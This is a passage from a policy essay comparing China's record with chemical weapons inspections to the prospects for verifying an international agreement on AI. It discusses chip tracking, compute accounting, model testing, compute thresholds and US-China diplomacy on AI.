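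The same is probably true of the chemical treaty. China has hosted hundreds of routine inspections, which attract almost no public attention. A government that cared only about its image could have ratified the treaty publicly and then hindered the inspectors.

### American pressure and Chinese specialists

If American pressure brought China into the Convention, there should be signs of a threat or a bargain. Medeiros gives examples of both from other fields. China made promises about missile exports in 1991, 1994 and 2000, each time after the United States had imposed or threatened sanctions. In 1997 China promised to end nuclear cooperation with Iran, and the United States put into effect a long-delayed agreement on nuclear trade with China.

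No comparable deal is known for the chemical treaty. Washington was in a weak position to press for Chinese ratification while its own Senate was holding up the treaty. China ratified before the sanctions of May 1997, so they cannot have caused its decision. Medeiros's thesis makes the fullest case for American influence, but it concentrates on nuclear weapons and missiles. He attributes Chinese and American cooperation in the chemical talks to a shared view of the danger and a common interest in strengthening the ban. Pressure probably did more to tighten China's rules on chemical exports than to get it to accept inspections.

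The explanation based on specialists has a similar weakness. From the early 1980s Stanford University hosted researchers from Chinese military and foreign ministry institutes, and other American institutions later ran similar programmes. Medeiros estimated that by 2001 China had three to four times as many arms control experts as 20 years earlier. But much of this work dealt with nuclear weapons and missile defence. To show that specialists won the argument over the chemical treaty, one would want evidence that they were making it before 1993, or at least before the end of 1996. The foreign ministry set up its arms control department only in 1997, after the legislature had approved ratification.

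China's negotiators knew the treaty best and were among its harshest public critics. They were speaking under instructions, so their private advice may have been different. Expertise clearly mattered once China had decided to join, because someone had to write the regulations, list the chemicals and find the factories. Medeiros reports that a vice-premier headed the implementation office. An official of that rank could overrule a reluctant ministry, which probably helped the inspectors more than academic expertise did.

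### Inspections that China could bear

China's record best fits the explanation that it accepted inspections because they were limited, since it has generally complied where the limits were firm and objected where they were weak. It admits routine inspectors to declared plants, where the rules set the notice and procedure, and most kinds of plant are covered by a yearly ceiling on inspections. Its complaints are mostly about inspections that could grow in number, selection methods it did not approve, challenge inspections that another government could abuse, and investigations that can be created by majority vote.

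The limits did not persuade Beijing at first. The August 1992 draft already contained them when China's ambassador said the treaty would open far too many plants. Experience may have done more to reassure officials. Medeiros wrote in 2001 that China had permitted "over a dozen inspections", and the OPCW had begun visiting plants that make unlisted chemicals only in 2000. China now receives 33 industry inspections a year. The number of inspections grew gradually, so officials had time to learn whether visits damaged companies or exposed military secrets before the visits became frequent.

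Iran's declaration suggests what might have driven a suspicious government out of the treaty. Iran reserved the right to withdraw if its confidential information leaked, if the OPCW treated members unequally, or if other members imposed trade restrictions incompatible with the treaty. In its 1997 declaration, China said it was "firmly opposed" to any abuse of verification that endangered its sovereignty and security, but it did not threaten to leave. Since then, China's main complaints have concerned the number and distribution of industry inspections, not stolen secrets.

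### India and the countries that stayed out

| Country | Ratified or joined | Declared a stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| India | September 1996 | Yes |
| China | April 1997 | No |
| United States | April 1997 | Yes |
| Pakistan | October 1997 | No |
| Iran | November 1997 | No |
| Russia | November 1997 | Yes |
| Libya | January 2004 | Yes |
| Syria | September 2013 | Yes |
| Israel | Signed in 1993, never ratified | – |
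| North Korea, Egypt | Never signed | – |

India had more to give up than China, because it declared a stockpile and had to destroy it under inspection. It also had no comparable claim against Japan. Yet India ratified almost eight months before China, without waiting for the United States and before anyone knew when the treaty would take effect. Members then elected an Indian diplomat, Prabhakar Menon, as the first chair of the Executive Council.

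India was meanwhile refusing to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other members to have them. The chemical treaty bans chemical weapons for every member. India's choices suggest that a government protective of its sovereignty may accept intrusive inspections more readily when its rivals must accept them too. China's case is less clear evidence of this, because China is one of the five countries that the nuclear treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

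India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, so it too could do without chemical weapons. But having nuclear weapons is not enough to make a state join the Convention. Israel is widely believed to have had them for decades and has never ratified it, and North Korea has built them since the treaty took effect and still has not joined.

Most of the important countries that stayed out of the convention in the 1990s were in regions where governments feared an attack by their neighbours. The 1996 editorial predicted that some Middle Eastern countries would wait for progress on regional peace and nuclear arms control. Libya and Syria joined only after their security situations changed sharply, Libya as it made peace with the West and Syria under the threat of American air strikes. None of these countries had a chemical industry on the scale of China's or India's, so they also had less trade to lose.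 With so few cases, it is hard to say whether security or trade mattered more.

### The conditions that mattered most

China probably had several reasons to join, and some of them mattered more for signing than for ratifying or for putting up with inspections ever since. These are the conditions that the evidence supports best, in rough order of strength:

1. The rules set firm limits in advance. A government can work out which sites inspectors may visit, how much notice they must give and roughly how many visits to expect, and other members cannot easily change this by a majority vote.
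2. The government does not depend on the banned activity for its security. Its military plans, and the terms it demands in talks on other weapons, should show whether this is so.
3. Its main rival accepts the same legal duties no later than it does. The dates on which each side becomes bound will show this.
4. Inspectors can answer their question without learning the secrets that the government and its companies most want to protect. Practice inspections can test this before anyone signs.
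5. Members receive something specific that outsiders cannot get, such as a legal claim, access to a market or a vote on rules that will affect them.
6. The agreement will take effect on a known date whether or not the government joins, and latecomers will miss decisions that matter to them.

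## What an AI inspection would have to check

An OPCW inspector at a pesticide factory compares tanks, invoices and pipework with the company's declaration. An inspector at a data centre would find rows of near-identical computers that look much the same whether they are answering customers' questions, forecasting the weather or training a new AI model. To tell these activities apart, the inspector would need evidence of what the computers had done, and some of that evidence is among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

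### What an agreement might limit

A company creates an AI model by training it. Thousands of specialised chips work through huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, uses many of the same chips. An agreement could limit either activity, or the chips themselves:

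| What the agreement limits | What inspectors would examine | Nearest chemical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Number or location of AI chips | Chips, buildings, sales records | Declared plants and equipment |
| Computation used to train a model | Activity logs, power use, network traffic, training records | Production thresholds |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests of the model | Sampling and analysis |
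| Certain uses | Records of what the model did, and its safeguards | The rule that a chemical's purpose decides whether it is a weapon |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban large-scale training but let companies keep running existing services. Other proposals would allow training but require governments to test each new model for risks to international security.

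*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that no large undeclared data centres existed. Routine inspections under the Convention deal with the chemical equivalents of the first three tasks, and the Convention relies mainly on challenge inspections for the fourth.

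Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because armed forces would have to reveal too much.

### Chips and buildings

A declared data centre would be much like a declared chemical plant. A government would report who owns it, where it is and what chips it contains. Baker and colleagues think companies would find these facts easier to disclose than what they use the chips for. They would apply the rules only to operations that run thousands of advanced chips for months, much as the Convention exempts small chemical plants.

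MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately with current technology. MIRI wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, so it has an interest in showing that a halt is enforceable, but counting equipment is hardly speculative. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's entrances and perimeter as highly feasible within two years. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with missiles. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

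The most advanced chips are in one way easier to control than chemicals, because only a few factories can make them. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, which would also help reveal undeclared data centres. OPCW inspectors have no comparable way to track most chemicals. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading supplier, shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using American export controls on chips to test tracking methods that a broader agreement could adopt later.

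### What the chips were doing

Counting the chips in a building doesn't show what they computed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the inspector's question changes from "is this substance present?" to "is this capability dangerous?" Most chemical inspections also deal with plants and chemicals that have civilian uses, so they overstate the contrast when they compare a computer cluster with sarin, which has no civilian use.

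The bigger difference is the physical evidence. Making a nerve agent may leave residues in a plant's pipes and waste, and it requires suitable equipment. A chip looks the same after a training run as it did before, and it holds no lasting record of the work unless someone kept a log. Inspectors would therefore depend on records made during the run and need independent ways to check them.

Inspectors could check a site's power use and network traffic. Large-scale training produces patterns in both because many chips exchange data at high speed. MIRI suggests that inspectors could learn these patterns from sample jobs and then monitor a site from outside. Baker and colleagues think this could help distinguish training from inference but would be too coarse to enforce detailed rules about either.

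As a second method, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that intercepts every link between a data centre and the outside world and stores a hash of the traffic, which is a short code calculated from the data. If the company later produces the original data, inspectors can recalculate the code and confirm that nothing has changed, though they cannot read the data from the code alone. The device only collects this evidence, so inspectors would still need a separate, secure group of computers to check whether the work was legal.

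Inspectors could also use trusted computers to rerun randomly chosen segments of a training run and compare the results with the company's records. *OVIG* (2026) explains that training systems built for speed produce small numerical differences, which make an exact match difficult, and proposes a test that tolerates normal variation. Checking inference may be easier. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which does not cover training, can take milliseconds to produce evidence that a particular model gave a particular answer, where earlier methods took minutes.

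A blunter option in MIRI's draft treaty is to restrict the speed of the connections between chips, so that the chips can run existing models but are poorly suited to large-scale training. The Convention similarly made members disconnect equipment at former weapons plants. But a data centre would have to keep operating, so the restriction would also slow some legitimate work.

The two largest studies disagree somewhat about how soon the monitoring devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think that companies might design, build and install devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused effort. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems in the devices and the analysis of their data, and doubt that the security features already built into AI chips would withstand a determined government. Their caution seems justified for an agreement between rivals, since neither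 would rely on equipment that nobody had tested against a capable opponent.

### Testing a model

Testing a model is the nearest equivalent to taking a chemical sample. A chemist looks for known compounds, and two good laboratories should get the same answer. Inspectors testing a model have no fixed list of things to look for, and the model's score can depend on the questions asked and the tools and time it is given.

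A test can prove that a model is capable of something dangerous but not that it is incapable, because the inspectors may have prompted it badly or stopped too soon. MIRI says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues make much the same point in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 study from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. They conclude that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

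Inspectors would also have to know that the model they were testing was the one the company uses. At a chemical plant, they can watch staff draw a sample from a tank. For a model, they need a technical link between the weights in the test and the weights in service. Some chips offer "confidential computing", which runs an agreed program on encrypted data and certifies the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. MIRI expects basic versions of such tests soon but thinks existing chips may not be secure enough against governments.

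### Protecting the weights

Under managed access, a chemical company can cover a machine that has nothing to do with the inspection. An AI company often couldn't cover its weights, training data and code, because those are what the inspectors need to check. A chemist who remembers a reactor's layout has learned something useful but still doesn't have the factory, whereas anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying to train it.

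Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. The company's own data centre would first create hashes of its work. The company would later send the encrypted originals to the neutral site, where computers would check them against the hashes and then run the inspectors' tests. Only the results would leave the building, which would keep the weights hidden from the inspectors and the tests hidden from the company. Nobody has shown that such a site could resist the best government hackers, and Harack and colleagues list this problem among the subjects that need more research.

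The simpler approach is to let people in and edit their report, as Anthropic did with METR, an outside evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. OPCW reports are confidential too, so outsiders must also trust the chemical inspectors. But METR was there with the company's agreement, and a rival government would probably want more than a summary of evidence it couldn't see.

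Because AI models can be copied, an agreement also could not guarantee that a banned model was gone. Inspectors who watch a member destroy a chemical shell know that it no longer exists, but if they watched a company delete a model, they could not be sure that there was no other copy.

### Talking to staff

Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them the methods closest to ready. Training a leading model has involved many people who might notice a violation. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. It is uncertain how well interviews would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. Interviews may also become less effective as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people need to know what a project is for.

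The inspectorate would also have trouble competing with AI companies for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and nuclear inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access like that of its internal risk assessors. This could train people for inspection work, but the access is voluntary and a company can withdraw it.

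### Inspecting one large data centre

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 12,500 servers. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip.

The declaration would give the site's location, owner, power supply and chip serial numbers. The company would also have to account for how it used the chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log each job with its type, user, chip-hours and, where relevant, the model and data, and publish totals perhaps every two weeks. Running for two weeks, this site would have 33.6 million chip-hours to account for. With the shares in one of Dean and Larsen's examples, the declaration would look like this:

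| Declared use | Share | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make AI more capable | 64% | 21.5 million |
| Serving customers | 21% | 7.1 million |
| Other research | 4% | 1.3 million |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 1.3 million |
| Idle | 7% | 2.4 million |

The inspectors would start with the hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting visits to the largest clusters and checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering, which would protect trade secrets. The sample can be small. If 1 per cent of the servers did not match the declaration, a random check of 300 of the 12,500 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mismatch.

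Inspectors would next compare the logs with the power readings, much as chemical inspectors compare invoices with stock. If a site reported most of its chips idle but drew nearly full power, its operator would have to explain the difference. Inspectors would then repeat some of the recorded training on trusted computers, test the resulting model in a secure facility and interview engineers about the projects in the log. They could count servers and hold interviews today, but the log checks, repeated training and secure tests would need more development before rival governments could rely on them.

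Even good accounting would leave a large margin of error. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not be robust enough under pressure, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. At this site, 6 per cent of a year's capacity is about 7.5 × 10^25 operations, more than some leading models need for training. A 6 per cent error in a pesticide factory's accounts could also matter, but inspectors there can test the tanks for a banned product.

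Timing is another problem. The whole site could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days and 10^25 in under three. The chemical system gives days of notice and leaves long gaps between visits, so it would be too slow. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup. They also want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. That might get around the reluctance that has kept challenge inspections unused, but members would first have to agree on what counts as unusual.

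### Thresholds that move

A limit on training computation works more like the Convention's 200-tonne threshold for plants that make unlisted chemicals than like its schedules. It picks out large operations that deserve attention but does not identify a dangerous product. The chemical threshold has lasted because the amount of a chemical needed for a weapon changes little, whereas the computation needed for a capable model keeps falling.

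*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) reports that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the state of the art. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a Californian AI law, it described 10^26 as a starting point for regulation. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), says that the company has recommended 10^25 since June. In the same report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models.

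*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that "most" models need not include the strongest ones, which may have used more computing power. This is fair, but a rule meant to cover dangerous models would still fail if it covered only the very strongest.

Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If better algorithms halved the computation needed each year, a model that took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 a little over three years later. Each cut would also subject more companies and smaller data centres to inspection. About 5,000 H100 chips running for three months can perform 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so a threshold of 10^25 is near the bottom of the range that Baker and colleagues designed their methods for. They accept that no fixed limit on computation or capability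 can hold indefinitely. They think verification should focus on the newest models, so that governments can understand them and prepare defences before the same abilities become widespread.

Regulators could instead use "loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on it. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures but notes that loss does not reflect the later stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Limits based on capability tests would relate more directly to the danger, but those tests are still immature. These limits would also become outdated quickly. METR found that the length of software task a model can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, an increase of roughly tenfold in a year. The Convention's members hold review conferences only about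 every five years.

Another option is to limit all the computing power a company spends on making AI more capable, instead of the amount it uses in any single training run. Better algorithms would weaken this limit less than a limit on single runs, because companies need computing power for the experiments that produce better algorithms. But inspectors would have to decide which research counts. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) admit that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition and would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI.

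Any of these rules would need regular revision, and someone would need the power to revise them. If every member had to agree, the limits could be out of date before they took effect. A majority could act faster, but then a government could not know in advance what it would have to open to inspection. Knowing this in advance is the assurance China has valued most in the chemical system.

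## Whether China would accept inspections of its AI industry

China's main plan for governing AI contains nothing about verification or foreign inspectors. The United States has not offered to open its AI companies to inspectors either, and President Trump's science adviser rejects global governance of AI. Both governments would have to change their positions before any inspections could begin.

### What Beijing has proposed

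The fullest official text is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), released at a conference in Shanghai that July. Its 13 points include calls for risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and shared information about threats. It also suggests platforms for "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, which presumably means one country would accept another's test results without repeating the tests. The plan does not provide for declarations, inspectors or access to sites. It lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles and supports the open flow of only "non-sensitive" technology.

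Beijing asks for verification when it wants it, as in its November 2025 white paper, where it backed verification measures for the biological weapons treaty and for a ban on making fissile material. The AI plan leaves out verification, but it is mostly about development and cooperation, so the omission is not a refusal. In the white paper's chemical chapter, China's State Council Information Office also warned of growing security concerns about the combination of AI and chemicals that have both civilian and military uses.

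In July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be headquartered in Shanghai and promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists the organization's main functions as common technical standards, compatible systems and support for open-source software, but not inspection.

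Before the organisation was founded, TRT World described a Chinese policy document that dealt more with security. In it, China called for a UN framework for AI, an effort to prevent an AI arms race, and meaningful human control over weapons. Governments would probably want to verify each other's compliance with any such measures before relying on it.

### The talks with Washington

Chinese and American officials held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House described these measures. But Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that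 the White House did not define an incident. There would also be no check on whether either government had left incidents unreported.

In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the closest the talks have come to inspection, though comparing methods is far less intrusive than letting another country test your models.

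Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions and quotes Xi only on guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding would be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to see how armed forces make decisions.

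At the White House in September, Xi said China and the United States should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). That position leaves room for joint research and shared warnings but fits poorly with inspections, which governments want because they are guarding against each other.

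### Chinese scholars

Chinese scholars do not speak for the government, but some have described habits that would complicate an AI agreement. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu, 2025) argues that China developed its own approach to arms control as the weaker party in a nuclear relationship. China protects its military modernisation, puts building up forces ahead of reassuring others, and maintains a high level of secrecy. Wu was writing about nuclear weapons, but China is also trying to catch up in advanced chips, so the same approach may well apply to AI. Wu adds that this approach faces new challenges as China's nuclear capabilities grow. A stronger China might see more value in reassuring its rivals.

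Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) were more hopeful after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. They called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and thought the summit had helped make dialogue on the subject more practical. They were judging cooperation in general, which could grow a great deal without any inspections.

### Military and economic value

China could give up chemical weapons without weakening its armed forces much. AI is useful for intelligence, planning, cyber operations and weapons, and neither government proposes to give it up. Even the Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, would only require that a human be involved.

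AI is also important to China's growth plans. Its core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China had more than 6,200 AI companies.

China would give up less under a narrow agreement that covered only the largest training runs, or a few abilities such as helping to design biological weapons, and left ordinary services alone. Beijing might accept limits on abilities it had no use for or thought too dangerous for anyone to have. Xi's repeated insistence on human control suggests that Chinese leaders take the danger of losing control of AI seriously, at least in public. But the same model can write software, help plan a military operation and advise a terrorist, so limiting its dangerous abilities may also remove useful ones.

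China has previously accepted limits on something it valued militarily. It signed the nuclear test ban, but only after finishing its own tests. If that is a guide, Beijing would be more willing to limit AI after catching up with the United States.

American and Chinese accounts differ on how far behind China is, and both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had sought AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

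The terms of a limit would matter as much as the gap between the two countries. A freeze at existing levels of computing power would keep the weaker country behind, and Chinese negotiators would surely reject it if they thought that country was China. An equal ceiling for both would restrict the leader more and give the other side time to catch up. In the 1980s China demanded that the superpowers disarm first, and it could easily make the same argument about computing power.

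### Chips and what China might gain

Countries outside the Convention lost some of their trade in chemicals. The obvious counterpart for AI is access to advanced chips, which the United States already restricts. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip. AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

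The United States could offer better chips to Chinese data centres that accepted inspections. China would get chips unavailable to those outside the arrangement, and the United States could check where the chips went and perhaps what they were used for. But the United States would also be strengthening its main rival, which its export controls are meant to prevent.

The offer may also become less attractive to China with time. Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s as they tried to build up their own supply. Asia Times reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Low orders do not prove that China can manage without American chips, and if Bessent is right about the gap, better American chips should still be tempting. But Beijing may prefer a slower supply that it controls, because Washington can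 cut off American chips.

China's experience with the Convention would make it wary of a general promise about trade. Membership did not end American sanctions or export controls on chemicals, and China has complained about them ever since. An AI agreement would need to be much more detailed, for example by listing the chips it covers and specifying who could refuse a sale and on what grounds.

IAPS suggests testing methods for tracking chips through American export controls. This makes technical sense, but the tracking would begin as a way to enforce rules aimed largely at China. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the tracking devices would also help the United States gather intelligence or disable the chips. They would have less reason to object if the chips in American data centres carried the same devices and Chinese engineers could examine them.

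The shells that Japan left in China gave Beijing a reason to want chemical weapons inspectors on its soil. AI has no equivalent, though protection against cyberattacks might be the nearest substitute. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on weaknesses they share, including in cybersecurity. An agreement could give members early warning of software flaws that a new model had learned to exploit. These warnings would give China a reason to accept inspections only if they went well beyond what it will get from the incident channel anyway.

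### Standing without inspectors

Fear of being left outside the OPCW may have helped bring China into the Convention, but China can gain standing from AI diplomacy without admitting inspectors, because it now hosts an AI organisation of its own. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia among the founders and describes the organisation as a push to shape the rules outside the UN system. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the signing. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.

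The Convention was going to take effect with or without China, but an AI agreement without China would omit one of the two countries it was mainly about. Chinese officials could therefore wait, knowing that other countries would still need them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers one way to make staying out less attractive. American allies would form an agency without China, and American chip controls would encourage countries to join it. The agency might attract countries that want chips, but Beijing would probably see it as another Australia Group, with inspectors added.

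The Shanghai organisation could still be useful, because inspectors need standards to check against and one of its functions is to set common ones. If Beijing wanted the organisation to look serious about safety, it might even propose some form of testing. But Washington probably wouldn't trust test results from a body that China founded and hosts.

### Whether Washington would accept inspections

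China ratified the Convention within a day of the US Senate's vote, and it would probably watch the American position on AI as closely because, as Baker and colleagues explain, a government that limits its own AI while a rival does not could put itself at a strategic disadvantage. So the same conditions have to be met in the United States, and at present they are met no better there than in China.

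American officials see their country's lead in AI as a source of safety. Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. China, by contrast, says it wants an international framework, but without inspectors.

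Secrecy may be an even greater problem for Washington. In a memo described in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Officials who believe this will not want inspectors from China, or inspectors they think China could recruit, near a model's weights. If American models are ahead, American companies also have more to lose from a leak than Chinese companies do.

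Congress might add its own restrictions to an AI agreement, as it did with the Convention. The equivalent of a chemical sample could be a copy of a model or the records of its training. If Congress barred these from leaving the country, as it did with chemical samples, inspectors could not test American models at a neutral site abroad. China would ask for the same exemptions.

Bessent has said that Washington wants more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Inspections would provide far more transparency than an alert channel, and the United States has already opened its chemical industry to foreign inspectors. But American officials usually speak of transparency as something they want from China, and they would have to offer as much in return.

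### Secrets and open models

Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, so a foreign laboratory can download and test them without sending anyone to China. Theft of these weights is not a concern because they are already public. Joint tests of published models would therefore be one of the easiest ways to begin.

Such tests would miss any stronger model that a company had not released. Published weights also do not reliably show how much computation was used in training, so inspectors checking a limit on computation would still need the company's records and access to its data centres.

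Open models could also make a broader agreement harder to reach. A company can block a dangerous use of a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Rules to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would therefore restrict open releases most. China promotes open-source AI in its 2025 plan, and its new organisation has a mandate to support it. Beijing might see such rules as an attack on one of the areas where its companies do best.

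### Two readings of the chemical record

China's experience with chemical inspections is arguably a good sign for AI inspections. China already has the offices and rules for inspections, and it is used to hosting inspectors. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which hosts the OPCW's teams, also oversees much of the computing industry, so it would start with relevant experience. China's early objections also weren't final, since it signed the Convention five months after saying that it might not.

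One reason not to rely on this record is that China built most of this system because it had already decided to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The offices and rules show that China can carry out an agreement, but they would do little to persuade its leaders to sign another. China's leaders also seem not to have wanted the chemical weapons they gave up, whereas they want AI a great deal.

A defender of the comparison could answer that China wanted its chemical industry too. It let foreign inspectors into a growing sector with valuable secrets, and its main complaints since have not been about stolen formulas. This is the best argument that China might accept AI inspections, because it compares AI companies with pesticide factories rather than stocks of mustard gas.

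But a pesticide factory could go on making as much pesticide as it could sell, and inspectors came to confirm that it was not making something else. An agreement that limited the training of more capable models would restrict the product that AI companies are competing to make. Chemical weapons inspections are therefore a poor guide to whether China would accept a pause or a cap on training. They are a much better guide to whether it would accept an agreement that let companies develop AI freely and only banned certain uses or required safety tests.

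The sceptics also have the better argument about military sites, since China has never had to open an undeclared one. Some of the AI work that most worries Washington would presumably take place in Chinese military laboratories, where American officials already suspect drug and toxin research is under way. Beijing might accept an agreement limited to declared commercial data centres, but that could leave the military work uninspected.

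China's record on chemical weapons inspections is a better guide to how it would behave after joining an AI agreement than to whether it would join. If it did join, China would probably file its declarations, receive inspectors efficiently and resist almost every attempt to widen the rules.

### Designs closest to what China has accepted

Fixed rules would be the feature that most appealed to Beijing, but they would be among the hardest to keep effective. Members could avoid voting on each change by agreeing in advance on a schedule for tightening the limits. If the threshold for inspection began at 10^26 operations and halved every year, it would be 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given model by three-quarters each year, a model that once took 10^26 operations would by then take only about 1.6 × 10^24. That is roughly an eighth of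 the new threshold, so the model would escape inspection. A steeper schedule would avoid this, but it would subject many smaller companies to inspection if algorithms improved more slowly.

A ceiling on visits would also appeal to China. Under the Convention's formula, a country with 100 declared sites would receive at most eight inspections a year. Suppose those sites were data centres and one of them carried out a banned training run lasting 29 days. Inspectors choosing dates and sites at random would have about a one in 160 chance of visiting that site during the run. A ceiling would therefore be tolerable only if instruments monitored the sites between visits. China would then have to accept permanent monitoring equipment, a much larger step than admitting a few chemical weapons inspectors for a day.

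Equal treatment is hard to define when countries have different numbers of sites. In the OPCW, China has argued for spreading inspections more evenly among countries, because it has so many chemical plants. If the United States has more of the largest data centres, an equal number of visits per country would give each American site a smaller chance of inspection. Chinese negotiators might then prefer inspections in proportion to size, which would catch more violations but require Washington to accept the larger share.

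Beijing would want decisions by consensus, which would be hard to avoid with only two indispensable members. Either government could then block new rules or a finding against itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* deals with part of this problem. China and the United States would each run its own verification effort, and the treaty organisation could not withhold information from either, so each could reach its own conclusions without a vote. The draft also includes challenge inspections modelled on the Convention's, which China would probably find much harder to accept.

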